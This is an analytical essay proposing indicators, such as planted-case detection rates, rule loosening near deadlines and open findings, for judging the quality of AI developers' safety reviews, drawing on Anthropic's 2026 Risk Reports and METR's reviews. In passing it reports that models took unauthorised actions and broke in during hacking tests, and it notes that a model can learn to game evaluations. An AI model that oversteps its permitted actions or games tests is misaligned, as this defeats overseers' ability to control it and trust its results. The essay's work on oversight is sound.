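A company could do thorough reviews and ignore them. The share of reviews that change a decision is meant to detect this, but "decision" must be strictly defined. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. When it published the review in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Such a revision would change a document but might not lead to any change in a product.

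A developer could measure how often reviews change its decisions by listing in advance the decisions that count, such as restricting a product, delaying an update or adding a safeguard, and recording its plans before each review. The best rate would be below 100%, because if nine out of ten reviews led to new restrictions, the tests before release would probably be missing too many faults.

The share of problems that outsiders find first is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers four incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during hacking tests. Anthropic had reported three of them and the UK AI Security Institute had reported the other, so the outsiders' share is 25%. That other incident happened in the institute's own tests, where Anthropic could hardly have noticed it first, and leaving it out reduces the share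 to zero. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned of a second problem on the contractor platforms from an outside tip in April. This is more troubling because Anthropic was responsible for access to its models there.

Counting outside reviews would give the same weight to reviews that differ greatly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's separate review of the same report's section on automated research, published on November 5, was part of a wider assessment.

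### Rules that loosen near a deadline

A developer can avoid missing a commitment by loosening it first. This indicator counts the commitments a developer loosens within 90 days before or after the date they would have applied. It would include Anthropic's move to a longer evaluation interval after overrunning the old one by three days.

On a strict reading, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company loosened four rules and tightened one in the 90 days before its August Risk Report. Anthropic made five changes on July 8, 37 days before the report. Three of them loosened the rules. Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research, reduced the number of employees who must see the full report, and let the report describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. Another change tightened the rules by requiring Anthropic to disclose its redactions,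 and the fifth clarified that several outside reviewers could divide a report among themselves. The other loosened rule was the threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic revised on May 26, 80 days before the report.

A slightly longer window gives a different impression. On April 29, 107 days before the report, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and formally required that the Trust receive regular briefings. With a 120-day window, the count is four loosened and four tightened. Anyone using this indicator should therefore choose the window before looking at the dates, and count both kinds of change.

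In explaining the July changes, Anthropic said it expected the earlier coverage date to make thorough reports easier, because staff would not have to add recent events at short notice. It also said that the research threshold had been hard to apply. That is plausible, since people often discover that a rule is badly written when they first apply it. The August report has a section on changes to the policy, which makes them easier to find.

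In the policy, Anthropic also says it will strive to avoid making the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Outsiders can see when a goal changes, but to use this as a test they would need to know whether Anthropic had been about to miss it.

### Early and late warnings

The hours experts spend on reviews, results on planted cases and the age of unfixed findings are leading indicators of review quality, meaning that they change before harm happens. Incidents and the share of problems that outsiders find first are lagging indicators, which change afterwards.

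Lagging indicators record real failures, but they can arrive too late to be very useful. Anthropic published its February Risk Report while the filters on the contractor platforms were still off, and it has since acknowledged that the report did not consider those platforms as a source of risk. In August, according to The Next Web, it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Anyone judging the February review by its known failures would have had to wait about six months for this one.

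Leading indicators give earlier warning but depend on an assumption about what causes harm. Reviewers with half the time will probably miss more, but a developer should check this against its own record. If reviewers caught a falling share of planted cases over several years and serious incidents did not become more common, the planted cases might be testing for the wrong problems. The developer might also have been lucky, or might not have found the incidents yet.

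### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. When no one is judged on lateness, a review that finishes on time suggests an organised team with enough staff. But if a manager's bonus depends on punctuality, the team may have met the deadline only by cutting unfinished work.

Anthropic said it abandoned its three-month interval because the deadline had led teams to test often when they could have tested more thoroughly, which fits the law. But a developer could say this of almost any target it misses. The explanation is more convincing when the developer replaces the bad measure with a better one and shows improvement on it.

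AI models raise a similar problem, because a model can learn to do well on a test without behaving better elsewhere. In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic explicitly considered this possibility and judged the risk to be low in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

A developer can make its indicators harder to game by pairing each one with another that would get worse if the first were gamed. For example, it could pair on-time completion with the number of planted cases found, because a team that rushes to be on time will tend to find fewer. Someone outside the review team should choose those cases and replace most of them each time, so that reviewers can't learn them. Keeping perhaps a fifth of the cases secret and unchanged would still allow comparison between years. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to be free to set their own measures and to protect their criteria against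 gaming, so that audits don't become a box-ticking exercise.

### Small numbers

Two Risk Reports a year provide very little data. A developer with a one in five chance of being late with each report would still have an 11% chance of publishing all ten reports on time over five years. The one outside discovery among Anthropic's four incidents is equally weak evidence. If the four were a random sample, the true share of incidents discovered by outsiders could be anywhere from under 1% to about 81%, with 95% confidence.

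Planted cases have an advantage here because a developer can create as many as it needs. Reviewers who find 80% of cases on average will find six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time, so a fall from eight to six may be bad luck. A fall from 80 to 60 out of 100 would almost certainly mean that reviews had got worse, unless the cases had become harder.

For rarer events, describing each case is better than reporting a percentage. For example, a finding that has stayed open for a year should be explained, whatever the average time findings stay open.

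### Why more reported incidents may be good news

A developer that looks harder finds more incidents, as the searches of old test records in 2026 showed. If 40 incidents happen in each of two years, and the developer finds 25% of them in the first year and 60% in the second, the number it reports can rise from 10 to 24. If use of its products doubled over the same period, the rate of incidents relative to use would have halved.

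Counts from incident databases can also mislead. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is about the August Risk Report itself. A company that stopped publishing such reports would generate fewer of these entries. The monitor lists the hacking incidents separately, so a careless count could include the same events more than once.

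Some readers give companies credit for disclosure. The August report slightly improved Zvi's view of Anthropic, assuming the company was not hiding the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would reveal them all. The report also includes a critique by Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents. According to the iXBT article, the critique described the report as mostly candid but one section as more reassuring than the full record supported.

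A count may need more detail even when it has a denominator, as with the six runs out of 141,006 that Anthropic linked to its models' break-ins. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the rate is better or worse than another year's or another company's.

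### Four figures worth publishing

A developer could tell outsiders a good deal with four figures:

- the date of the last full review of each deployed model, with the model's share of use in a broad band such as 10–25%
- the share of planted cases that reviewers found, with the number planted and who chose them
- expert hours per release, as an index that starts at 100 in the first year
- the number of serious findings still open, and the age of the oldest.

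None of these measures requires publishing customers' conversations. Together they cover the timeliness, depth and effect of reviews, and the bands and index hide most of what a rival would want to know about sales and staffing. Some developers may already have part of the data. For example, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on evaluations of the company's automated internal monitoring.

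Security is a reasonable objection to publishing the planted-case results. Announcing that a developer missed 40% of fraud cases might encourage fraudsters. The developer could instead publish one combined figure after a six-month delay and give the breakdown to an auditor. A serious attacker would still learn that the monitoring was imperfect, but probably assumed so already.

Lawyers would probably object most to the list of open findings. A person harmed by a product could use the list to argue that the company knew of a fault and kept selling. That gives the company a reason to fix faults sooner, but also a reason not to record them, which could leave everyone worse off. Publishing only the number of open findings and the age of the oldest reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A confidential report to a regulator would reduce it further, though the public would then have to trust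 the regulator to act.

Companies could also fairly complain that readers will compare figures that aren't comparable. One developer's planted cases may be much harder than another's, and an hour of a virologist's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a general tester's. The figures are more useful for comparing a company with its own past, as long as it says when its methods change. But a developer that reported finding 70% of its planted cases might still look worse than a rival that published nothing, so few companies are likely to publish first unless regulators or large customers ask all of them for the same figures.
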